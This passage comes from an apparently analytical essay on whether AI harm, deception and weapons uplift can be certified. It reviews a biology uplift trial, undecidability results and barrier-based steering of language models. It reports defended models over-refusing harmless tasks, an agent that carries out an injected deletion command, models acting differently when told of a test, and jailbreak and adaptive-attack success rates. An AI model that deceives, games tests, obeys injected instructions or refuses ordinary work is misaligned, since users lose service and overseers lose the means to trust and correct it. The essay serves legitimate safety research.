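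Finding that out is difficult, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains with examples. A stick insect's shape misleads predators, but the insect cannot do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may simply have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and Smith and colleagues are concerned with this last kind of deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog, but a researcher who sees only the wrong answers cannot tell. Knowing how the behaviour changes when the listener's beliefs change would help, for example whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

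The problem of the novel also arises with language models. In one honesty test, the model plays a guard who must hide a security breach from the US president. When Smith and colleagues ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the guard snapping to attention with a face like a mask. The researchers doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, because it seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that the researchers think the prompt may have changed its beliefs, in which case its false answers were sincere.

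Knowing what an animal wants makes it easier to infer what it believes from what it does. But a language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain. Smith and colleagues suggest that, at worst, there may be no single correct answer about what a current model believes and wants.

A conservation argument depends on whether every deception uses some common ingredient. Smith and colleagues say that deception requires the ability to state a known falsehood, and infer that a reliable detector of known falsehoods would also catch strategic deception. Mary's reply to John is a counterexample, since every word of it was true. Smith and colleagues also suggest asking follow-up questions, which is more promising. John could have asked Mary directly whether she had seen Valentino, and she would have had to confess, refuse to answer or lie. But false statements are still not present in every deception,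 and neither are statements of any kind, because people can deceive by staying silent.

### Weapons assistance as uplift

An AI system assists with a weapon to the extent that it raises a person's chance of success, an effect called uplift. If the chance is p₁ with the system and p₀ without it, uplift can be measured as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. These measures can rank cases differently. A rise from 1% to 2% has a higher ratio than a rise from 50% to 60% (2 versus 1.2) but a smaller difference (1 percentage point versus 10).

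The value of p₀ depends on the person and the rest of the world. If a textbook prints an explanation of a laboratory technique that was previously available only from an AI system, a novice's uplift from the system falls, even though the system has not changed. Other AI systems also affect p₀. If ten companies offer equally knowledgeable models, each could truthfully report that its own model adds nothing to what the other nine provide, even if the ten together have made a dangerous task much easier.

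Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the system with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

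The trial had five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a type of virus common in gene therapy, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

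The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

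Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may have had no effect or even modestly reduced the chance of success, but a threefold improvement is unlikely.

The null result on the main outcome is weak evidence, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than today's. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as someone making a weapon would have to. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

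Even with a perfect trial, researchers would have to choose how to measure the AI's help. In this trial, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's on the main outcome but 1.25 times on growing cells. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful uplift.

### The argument from identical outputs

Deception and weapons assistance both raise a general problem for certificates. A mechanical procedure checks a certificate by reading a record, which might be a system's outputs, its code or a complete log of what it did. If two situations produce the same record but only one is harmful, the procedure gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

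Let H(s) be 1 if situation s is harmful and 0 otherwise. If X(s) = X(t) but H(s) ≠ H(t), then no function f can satisfy f(X) = H in both situations, however much computing power it uses.

How much this rules out depends on what the record contains. If X is only the text of a statement, the honest and dishonest estate agents have the same record. If X also includes everything in the speaker's mind, their records differ, but Ibbieta's record is the same wherever his comrade is hiding. Deception in the traditional sense is therefore context-dependent, meaning that a system can deceive in one situation and not in another even if its state and output are identical in both. The textbook example shows that uplift is context-dependent too.

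An attempt to deceive may be different. Under the definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, it depends on what the model considers false and what it is trying to do, not on whether it succeeds. If those things depend only on the model's internal state and its input, then two situations with the same internal state and input also match in whether the model attempts to deceive. The argument from identical outputs would not rule out a certificate based on the whole system. But anyone designing one would have to work out which beliefs and aims, if any, a network's billions of numbers represent, which is the obstacle Smith and colleagues describe.

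Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. Their example is the command delete_user(7731), which removes a user's account. The command is harmless if an administrator asked for it, but not if the request came from a stranger's text that the agent retrieved. An action a exceeds its authority when auth(a), the authority it uses, is not contained in A, the authority the user granted. Neither A nor the origin of the request appears in the command, so no function of the command alone can determine whether it is harmful.

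Li and Zhao go further and claim that the model never sees the information it would need. Their own opening example suggests otherwise. A retrieved document asks an agent to delete user 7731 as a demonstration for testing. The ordinary model refuses, but a version trained to resist such attacks carries out the deletion, and it complies with 78% of attacks of this kind. The ordinary model presumably found some clue in the text that the request was illegitimate. The command itself contains no such clue, but the agent reads much other text before writing it.

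They contrast action harm with content harm, such as toxic language or disinformation, which they treat as depending only on the output. On their account, a piece of disinformation is equally harmful no matter who asked for it. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give reasons to doubt this. For example, "They should all be killed" sounds like a call for violence on its own, but not after the sentence "I launched experiments with a bug in them."

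Li and Zhao could reply that both sentences are part of the output, but Rauh and colleagues also describe differences that lie outside the text. Wording that is acceptable in a news summary may be out of place in a customer service chat. Some harms appear only across many outputs, as when a model describes doctors as men far more often than as women, although "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself.

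Several of Li and Zhao's examples of content harm, including defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing, also depend on outside facts. An accusation is usually defamatory only if it is false, and a leaked password does little damage once its owner has changed it. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of what they add to someone's existing ability to make one. The contrast is therefore better understood as one of degree. Someone can judge a racial slur mostly from its text but needs far more than the text to judge a delete command. Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action as an open problem.

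### Adding context to the record

An obvious reply to the argument is to add the missing facts to the record X. If X contains everything that harm depends on, two situations with the same X cannot differ in harm. This works well for the delete command. A program outside the model can store the list of permissions the user granted and check each action against it. Such checks are the basis of least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the authority its task requires.

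The record would have to be much larger for deception. In Ibbieta's case, it would need to include where the comrade was hiding and what the guards believed. A certificate based on such facts also stops being valid when they change, just as the chatbot stopped being accurate when the railway changed its timetable. And some of the facts come from people with a reason to lie, such as someone who wants help with a pathogen and might claim to be a vaccine researcher.

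Uplift raises a further difficulty because it depends on what would have happened without the system, which a log of actual events cannot record. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive again.

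Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so records of who lived and who died are not enough to distinguish them. The first kills nobody, while the second kills 20% of patients, half of whom (10% of all patients) would have recovered without treatment. Identifying this difference requires a causal model, which specifies how each outcome comes about and therefore what would have happened under a different choice.

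Randomized trials have the same limitation. Suppose 5 novices in 100 would succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and 5 different ones would succeed with it, because the AI helps some people and misleads others. The success rate is 5% either way, so the average uplift is zero, even though the AI enables five people to do something they could not have done without it. The similar completion rates that Hong and colleagues found do not rule this out, because no participant could go through the trial both with and without AI.

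Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about objectives that score only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as standard training objectives do. They call these objectives factual. Under mild conditions, every factual objective has some change of environment after which an agent pursuing it can choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained in the new environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have served the user at least as well with less expected harm. The theorem does not apply to objectives that use a correct causal model, but nobody has such a model for a large language model and its millions of users.

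### Forbidding harmless cases too

A certificate can be useful without matching harm exactly. A cautious rule, like the ban on ammonia, only needs to forbid every harmful case, and it may forbid some harmless ones too.

For any record, the least restrictive rule that prevents every harmful situation forbids each value of the record that occurs in at least one possible harmful situation. A rule that permitted any of these values would allow the harm in that situation. The drawback is the number of harmless situations the rule also forbids because they share a value with a harmful one.

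If the record is the output text, a rule that never permits deception must forbid every possible output, including silence, because each one deceives in some situation. Even a true statement can mislead a listener who draws the wrong conclusion from it, as John did, and silence can mislead a listener who expects a warning.

Uplift is more manageable, because a system that never answers gives no help. A company could block all questions about virology. This would inconvenience medical students and vaccine researchers, and it would still not stop all uplift, because AI seemed to help the novices in Hong and colleagues' study most with growing cells, which is routine in many branches of biology.

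Cautious systems can also have these drawbacks without providing the guarantee. Li and Zhao collect results on models trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A single word associated with attacks raised the rate of mistaken refusals by up to 50%. The trained models also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They still missed attacks that lacked the usual keywords, because their training had taught them to react to certain words, which attackers can avoid.

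A designer can make a rule forbid fewer harmless actions by basing it on more of the context, provided the extra information is reliable. For example, a rule based only on the command has to forbid every deletion to prevent the harmful ones, but a rule that also covers the user's permissions can allow the deletions the user authorised.

### Physical quantities that depend on context

Defenders of a conservation law could also point out that energy can depend on context. A 10 kg suitcase on the floor of a train moving at 20 metres per second has no kinetic energy when measured by a passenger, but ½ × 10 × 20², or 2,000 joules, when measured from the platform. Nothing inside the suitcase accounts for the difference, yet physicists use energy to show that some machines are impossible.

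The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that a system's entropy also depends on which large-scale variables an experimenter chooses to observe and control. Suppose a partition divides a box holding one mole of gas into two equal halves at the same temperature and pressure, and the gases on the two sides differ only in a property that one experimenter cannot detect. When the partition is removed, that experimenter sees no change and calculates no rise in entropy. A second experimenter, who can tell the gases apart, calculates a rise of R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. The second can also get work out of the mixing with a membrane that lets only one of the gases through. Both are right about what they can do with the variables they control.

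So dependence on context does not by itself rule out a conservation law for harm. In physics, however, a fixed rule describes how energy depends on the observer. Anyone who knows the suitcase's mass and velocity and the train's speed can convert the energy measured by the passenger into the energy measured from the platform. The two observers disagree about the suitcase's energy, but if each accounts for everything involved, they agree on whether a given perpetual motion machine is possible.

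Measures of harm also need a point of comparison, and the choice can change whether a ban on harmful actions forbids a particular action. Richens and colleagues compare the outcome of an action with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard medical practice. Compared with no treatment, their first treatment harms nobody. Suppose instead that the default is the second treatment, and that the two treatments' effects are independent. The first treatment fails 20% of patients, and the second would have saved 80% of those, so by this comparison the first harms 16% of patients.

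Someone with a complete causal model could calculate both figures but would still have to choose which default to use. Researchers also disagree about the form of the comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes several families of definitions and proposes one that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. For deception, the rival definitions give different answers about Ibbieta, and for uplift the result depends on whether a novice's alternative is a library, the internet or another company's AI.

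A regulator could settle some of these questions by decree, as officials did with the weights for radiation. It might define uplift as the improvement over what a novice with internet access and no AI could achieve. Trials could then estimate the average uplift from a model. But even if a company's model passed, the trials would not show what ten such models make possible together, or whether some people gain much more than the average.

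## What finite, checkable evidence can prove about behaviour

A trial shows how a system behaved with the people who took part, but a certificate would have to cover everything the system could ever do. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that such certificates are impossible for capable AI systems. Most build on a theorem about computer programs that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953.

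### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, and semantic if it depends only on the program's input-output behaviour. The theorem therefore does not cover "has fewer than 100 lines", which a computer can check by counting.

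The theorem follows from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this for every program. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applied it to its own code, then ran forever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

Predicting whether a program will ever do something forbidden is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish. For any harmless computation C, we can write a program that runs C and then, if C finishes, deletes a hospital's records. This program is safe exactly when C never finishes. An algorithm that could separate all safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

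*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is that no such number exists. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length, but proving it safe would mean proving the conjecture. The reachability score described earlier, which is 1 if a system can reach a harm and 0 if it can't, still has a definite value for this program, but no algorithm can calculate that score for every program.

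### Rules that certificates can confirm

Requiring a certificate is less demanding than requiring an algorithm that always gives an answer, because a certificate only has to be easy to check, not easy to find. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code alone whether each program may run. The gatekeeper uses rulebooks, which are procedures that check a proposed certificate for a program and always reach a verdict. A rulebook is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, and complete if every program of the relevant kind has a certificate that it accepts.

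The paper considers three rules:

1. Never act: the program never performs a specified forbidden operation.
2. Never leak: the program publishes the same values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
3. Always answer: the program eventually answers every input.

A violation of the first rule has a simple certificate. If a program performs the forbidden operation at step 5,000, the certificate is the number 5,000, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. But no sound rulebook can have a certificate for every safe program. If one did, we could find out whether a program C ever finishes by running C while searching all possible certificates for the program that runs C and then deletes records. Either C would finish or the search would find a certificate, which would show that C never finishes. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

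The third rule requires a program to answer every input, and no system of checkable certificates can cover all cases of compliance or all cases of violation. Consider a program that, given the number n, runs C for n steps, then answers 0 if C is still running and never answers if C has finished. It follows the rule exactly when C never finishes. A second program ignores its input, runs C, and answers only if C finishes, so it breaks the rule exactly when C never finishes. Certificates for every case of compliance, or for every case of violation, would therefore again solve the halting problem.

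Pérez-Acle also identifies which rules about visible behaviour certificates can confirm. For each such rule, a finite record of what the program did, taken from a list that a computer can generate, must be enough to show that the program follows the rule, whatever it does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, and Pérez-Acle advises people to write rules in that form where they can. But such a rule cannot replace a prohibition, because a program can publish the statement and then do the forbidden thing.

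### Comparing two runs

Another difficulty with the second rule is that it can't be checked from a single run. If a payroll program prints 7, nobody can tell from that run whether the 7 depends on a secret salary. They would also need to know what the program prints when the salary is different.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of conditions on the whole set of runs a system can have, called hyperproperties. An ordinary rule such as "never deletes a file" applies to each run separately. The paper's main example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

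A system can also stop satisfying a hyperproperty when a designer removes options from it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that prints 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, since they are always 0 and 1. If a designer removes the first two options, the system always prints the secret. Removing options can't break a rule that applies to each run separately, because it never adds a bad run.

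Pérez-Acle proves that neither compliance with the second rule nor violation of it has a complete rulebook. The proof for violations uses a program that prints 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the program runs another program, C, and prints 0 only if C finishes. The outputs therefore differ exactly when C never finishes, and a gatekeeper watching both runs can't tell whether a run will never print or is just slow.

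This result depends on treating a missing output as a leak. If the rule forbade only visible disagreements, in which the two runs publish different values at the same position, any violation would have a certificate: the number of steps needed to see both values. Pérez-Acle therefore limits the result to comparisons of complete outputs and does not extend it to every definition of confidentiality. Compliance with the weaker rule would still lack a complete rulebook, as it does for the first rule.

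An invariant can still prove a property that takes two runs to check. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to run two copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system. Suppose a program has a public counter and a secret balance, and each step adds 1 to the counter and doubles the balance. Two copies start with equal counters and different balances. The counters are equal at the start and every step keeps them equal, so their equality is an invariant. This proves that the counter reveals nothing about the balance. If the program added 1 only when the balance was above 100, the proof would fail, because the counters could then differ and reveal something about the balances.

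Clarkson and Schneider show that invariants can verify every k-safety hyperproperty, meaning any rule whose violation can be shown with some fixed number k of runs. They did not find a complete method for hyperproperties in general. Some confidentiality rules for nondeterministic systems require that for any two runs a suitable third run exists, and two copies of the system are not enough to check this.

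### Deception as a difference between runs

Deception also seems to depend on what the speaker would have said if she had believed something else. If the estate agent would have called the flat "recently renovated" whatever she believed about it, the buyer learns nothing from her description. We could check this by comparing a run in which she believes the flat was renovated with one in which she believes it was not.

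But honesty then requires almost the opposite of noninterference. An honest agent's description of the flat depends on what she believes, whereas noninterference would require her to give the same description in both runs. An agent who praises every flat in identical words satisfies noninterference because her words reveal nothing about her beliefs.

Heidenreich's preferred formula for lying describes a single situation, so one run could be enough to reveal a lie if the record included the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Comparing two runs is more useful for finding out what the speaker intends. For example, Smith and colleagues ask whether the dog keeps whining at a sceptical owner. Answering that means comparing two runs that differ only in what the owner believes.

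Two obstacles prevent this comparison from becoming a certificate. First, a tester can set a secret bit to 0 or 1, but nobody knows how to set one belief in a language model while leaving everything else the same. Second, noninterference specifies exactly how the two runs must match, but no such specification exists for deception. A doctor can explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a frightened patient and be honest with both. Deciding which differences are deceptive still requires judging what the words mean and why the speaker chose them.

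A narrower rule avoids both obstacles. A developer could require a system to take the same actions whether or not its input includes a notice that it is being tested. The notice then serves as the secret bit. If two inputs that differ only in the notice lead to different actions, the pair proves a violation, provided both copies of the system use the same random numbers. This would expose a system that behaves well only when it is told about a test, but not one that tells the same lie with or without the notice.

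### Programs that every rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would have accepted a false certificate. Since the rulebook is sound, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. We can add it to the rulebook as a special case, but the same construction then gives another safe program that the enlarged rulebook cannot certify.

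The omitted program contains the rulebook's code and a fixed amount of extra code, so a rulebook of n bits omits a program of n bits plus a constant. That constant can be large. When Pérez-Acle built the program for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code took up 938 to 949 characters.

A gatekeeper can always find out whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps by running it for T steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. Given any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before step T, its prediction is wrong.

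Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs built to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full number of steps was right at every limit. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran each program for half the steps.

Real computers have finite memory, which also makes every question about their behaviour decidable in principle. A program using m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't acted after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never act. But with just 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and any checker would need roughly that many for some programs.

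### Random programs

To see how often ordinary programs cause these problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Under the first rule, 1.6% were unsafe. A simple test runs each program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if nothing forbidden happens. The test missed 30.2% of unsafe 24-instruction programs when it ran for 8 steps, 2.9% at 16 steps and 0.2% at 32. At 128 steps or more, it caught every unsafe program at all 11 lengths.

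Longer tests did not remove every error in checking confidentiality. At 4,096 steps, the test still wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. A test that compared only the part both runs had published would pass these programs, but it would miss a leak in which one run stops early.

Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a restricted version of the language. Methods that never give a wrong answer, but may give none, reached a verdict on 98.2% of these programs for the first rule. For confidentiality, they reached a verdict on about 43% of the programs whose correct answer was known.

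These results show that hard cases are rare among random programs, which are a poor model of programs written to pass a test. A simple countdown can delay a forbidden operation until after a test ends. In one of Pérez-Acle's designs, a program that counts down from d performs the operation at step 2d + 3, so a program that starts from 2,047 performs it at step 4,097, one step after a 4,096-step test ends. Pérez-Acle does not offer the figures as estimates for deployed AI agents.

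### Accepting only what can be verified

None of this prevents a gatekeeper from certifying many programs. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is correct for every program, but a cautious gatekeeper can reject any program that lacks a proof. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set that the gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A, containing everything in O and nothing outside P, whose membership a computer can check:

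O ⊆ A ⊆ P

By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this job if and only if an algorithm can decide membership in some such A. If the gatekeeper is allowed to leave some programs undecided forever, certificates of membership in A are enough. The job is impossible when O includes every safe program, but may be easy when O is smaller.

Engineers already use this approach. The eBPF verifier in Linux admits extension programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof for the receiving computer to check. Such systems also reject some safe programs. Among the models Pérez-Acle examined, a rule that admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state models and 47.3% of the safe five-state models.

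The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to go further and build AI from components with proven safety properties. Omohundro argues that the halting problem doesn't prevent this, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable and don't need to verify arbitrary software. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) support this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, pointing out that engineers can build an unlimited number of systems from a few operations they have proved safe, as long as the ways of combining them preserve safety.

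One of their designs passes each of a model's outputs to a judge, a program that approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects an output, the system releases a standard approved one instead. "Every released output has the judge's approval" is then an invariant, however the model works inside. For A.H.'s straight line, the same method would replace any output above 0.95 with an acceptable one, without restricting W and b.

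The design requires the model to finish running, since the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, but an agent that calls a model repeatedly may not, so Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps. They stress that stopping makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed stopping makes other properties decidable, which is too strong. For any program C, Pérez-Acle gives a second program that, on input n, outputs 1 if C finishes within n steps and 0 otherwise. The second program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem. The claim holds if the inputs are also limited in size, as they are in Melo and colleagues' example of a network. A gatekeeper could then try every input, though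 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs.

The theorems therefore leave open the central practical question of whether engineers can verify enough of the AI systems people want to use, either as they are or after redesigning them.

### Broader claims of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about one finite machine is not enough, because an AI system that rewrites its own code may become a different machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe. The paper's impossibility results rest on a much stronger requirement, that a verifier be never wrong, never undecided and always fast for systems that can perform any computation and rewrite themselves without restriction.

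A lasting certificate is possible even for a system that never stops changing what it computes, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the system must eventually stop. Suppose a system answers 0 to every input today and rewrites itself each night to answer with the next whole number. A short proof by induction shows that it will always answer. The rewriting rule can still ruin other programs, as Gumbau Mezquita's theorem assumes, for instance by making any program that gives different answers to inputs 0 and 1 run forever. The theorem shows that no algorithm can predict the effect of a rewrite for every program, which doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

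In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) offers five arguments that perfectly safe AI is impossible. One is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so a random choice would have no chance of finding one. The reasoning is that some tiny change to a network's parameters can always make a safe system unsafe. A.H.'s line is a counterexample. With W = 0.5 and b = 0.2, its highest output is 0.7, and no tiny change to W or b brings it near 0.95. Yao's own experiment also fits the measure-zero claim badly, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies of a simple kind (0.372%) fell below the paper's hazard threshold.

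Another of Yao's arguments assumes that only one possible behaviour is safe. A system that answers yes or no to each of four possible inputs has 16 possible behaviours, so one in 16 would be safe. That fraction shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows. But if safety required only answering "no" to one particular input, half of all behaviours would be safe, however many inputs there were.

Yao also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which would make it hard in the worst case. Großmann (2026) reviews this and similar results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

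Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system cannot match human reasoning if it never makes a false claim and people assume that it never does. Their proof uses a program that refers to the system's verdict on that program. People who assume the system is accurate can prove that the program always stops, but the system can never give that answer. The result depends on defining human-level reasoning as solving every problem that a human can provably solve, so one failure is enough to fall short of it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, may avoid the conflict.

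Other papers reach similar conclusions by considering a broad class of systems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can correctly identify every agent with general intelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Such arguments show that a large class of systems contains hard cases. They apply to a particular AI system only if it is one of those cases, or if people require a single method to work for the whole class.

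These results also don't show whether anyone can define harm, because the main ones start from a definition. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event, Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the judge, and Yao assumes a function that assigns a degree of harm to each output.

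## Certificates built on a learned or written definition of harm

Once somebody has defined harm, engineers can try to prove that a system will never cause it. Barrier functions are a standard method for cars, robots and other machines that move continuously. Researchers have recently applied them to language models, with a neural network learning the definition of harm from examples.

### Barrier functions

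A barrier function assigns a number b to each state of a system. The states where b is at least 0 make up the safe set. A controller keeps the system in this set by choosing only actions that satisfy

ḃ ≥ −αb

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. When b is large, the system is far from danger and b may fall quickly. When b is 0, it may not fall at all. If b starts at b₀, it is still at least b₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative, and "b is at least 0" is an invariant.

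Take a car that is driving towards a wall and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The distance to the wall would be a poor barrier function, because a car 1 metre away and moving at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. A better choice is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

b = d − v²/10

Here d is the distance to the wall in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, and v²/10 is the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. Let α be 0.5. At 100 metres from the wall, b is 60, and the car may speed up by at most 2.5 metres per second squared. At 60 metres, b is 20, and the car must brake at 2.5 or more. At 40 metres, b is 0, and only full braking satisfies the condition.

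Full braking keeps b constant, so the controller always has at least one permitted action. The formula for b and this short calculation form a certificate that covers every approach to the wall.

The certificate also needs the necessity premise, which here is that every crash requires b to be negative. A car that hits the wall at speed v has d = 0, so b is −v²/10, and the premise holds. But the calculation depends on how well the car brakes. On ice, where the car might manage only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 100 metres to stop, and it could crash from a state where b was 20. The necessity premise is much harder to establish for a language model, because no formula connects the model's internal state to harm.

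### Steering a language model

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, treat text generation as a kind of motion. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. These states trace a path as the text grows. The method, BarrierSteer, tries to keep the path inside a safe set in three steps:

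1. Collect examples. People or an automated classifier label a large number of responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers run the model on each response and record its hidden state at every token. Each state takes the label of the whole response, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer also count as unsafe.
2. Learn the barrier. A small neural network learns to give b a value of at least 0 for the safe states and a negative value for the unsafe ones.
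3. Correct the path. If the model's next hidden state violates the barrier condition, the program makes the smallest change to the move that satisfies it.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and b is the first of them. The last state was (1, 0), and the model is about to move to (−2, 2), where b is negative. With α at 0.01, the condition requires the first number to rise by at least 0.02. The program therefore corrects the move from (−3, 2) to (0.02, 2), and the new state is (1.02, 2). The second number still becomes 2, because b does not depend on it.

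One correction does not always bring the state into the safe set. If the last state were (−5, 0) and the model were about to move to (−6, 2), the same rule would give (−4.94, 2), which is still outside. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorem guarantees only local progress towards the safe set, under simplifying assumptions about how hidden states change.

The researchers trained barriers for four small open models on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. They used nine kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives the success rate of the attacks and the models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, without and with BarrierSteer.

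| Model | Nine jailbreaks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge changed by less than 2 percentage points, and the models refused slightly more harmless requests. These are good results for a filter, but about half of the adaptive attacks still succeeded against Gemma, which had resisted all nine jailbreaks (the figure varied widely between runs). A larger α strengthens the steering. With α at 1, adaptive attacks on Qwen2 succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests and its general knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%.

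BarrierSteer can also combine barriers for different harms. The researchers trained one for each of 14 risk categories and merged them with a smooth formula that never exceeds the lowest of the 14 scores, so if the merged score is at least 0, all 14 scores are too. The rate of harmful responses from Qwen2 fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14.

Tran and colleagues say that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. Their finite set of examples can't cover the enormous number of possible texts. A hidden state can also look safe to the learned barrier and still lead to unsafe text, because the later layers of the network and the choice of words come after the check. Even with a perfect proof that b stays above 0, the necessity premise would still have to be tested by experiment. The experiments also relied on a learned definition of harm, because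 they used another classifier to determine which attacks had succeeded.

### Certifying a conversation

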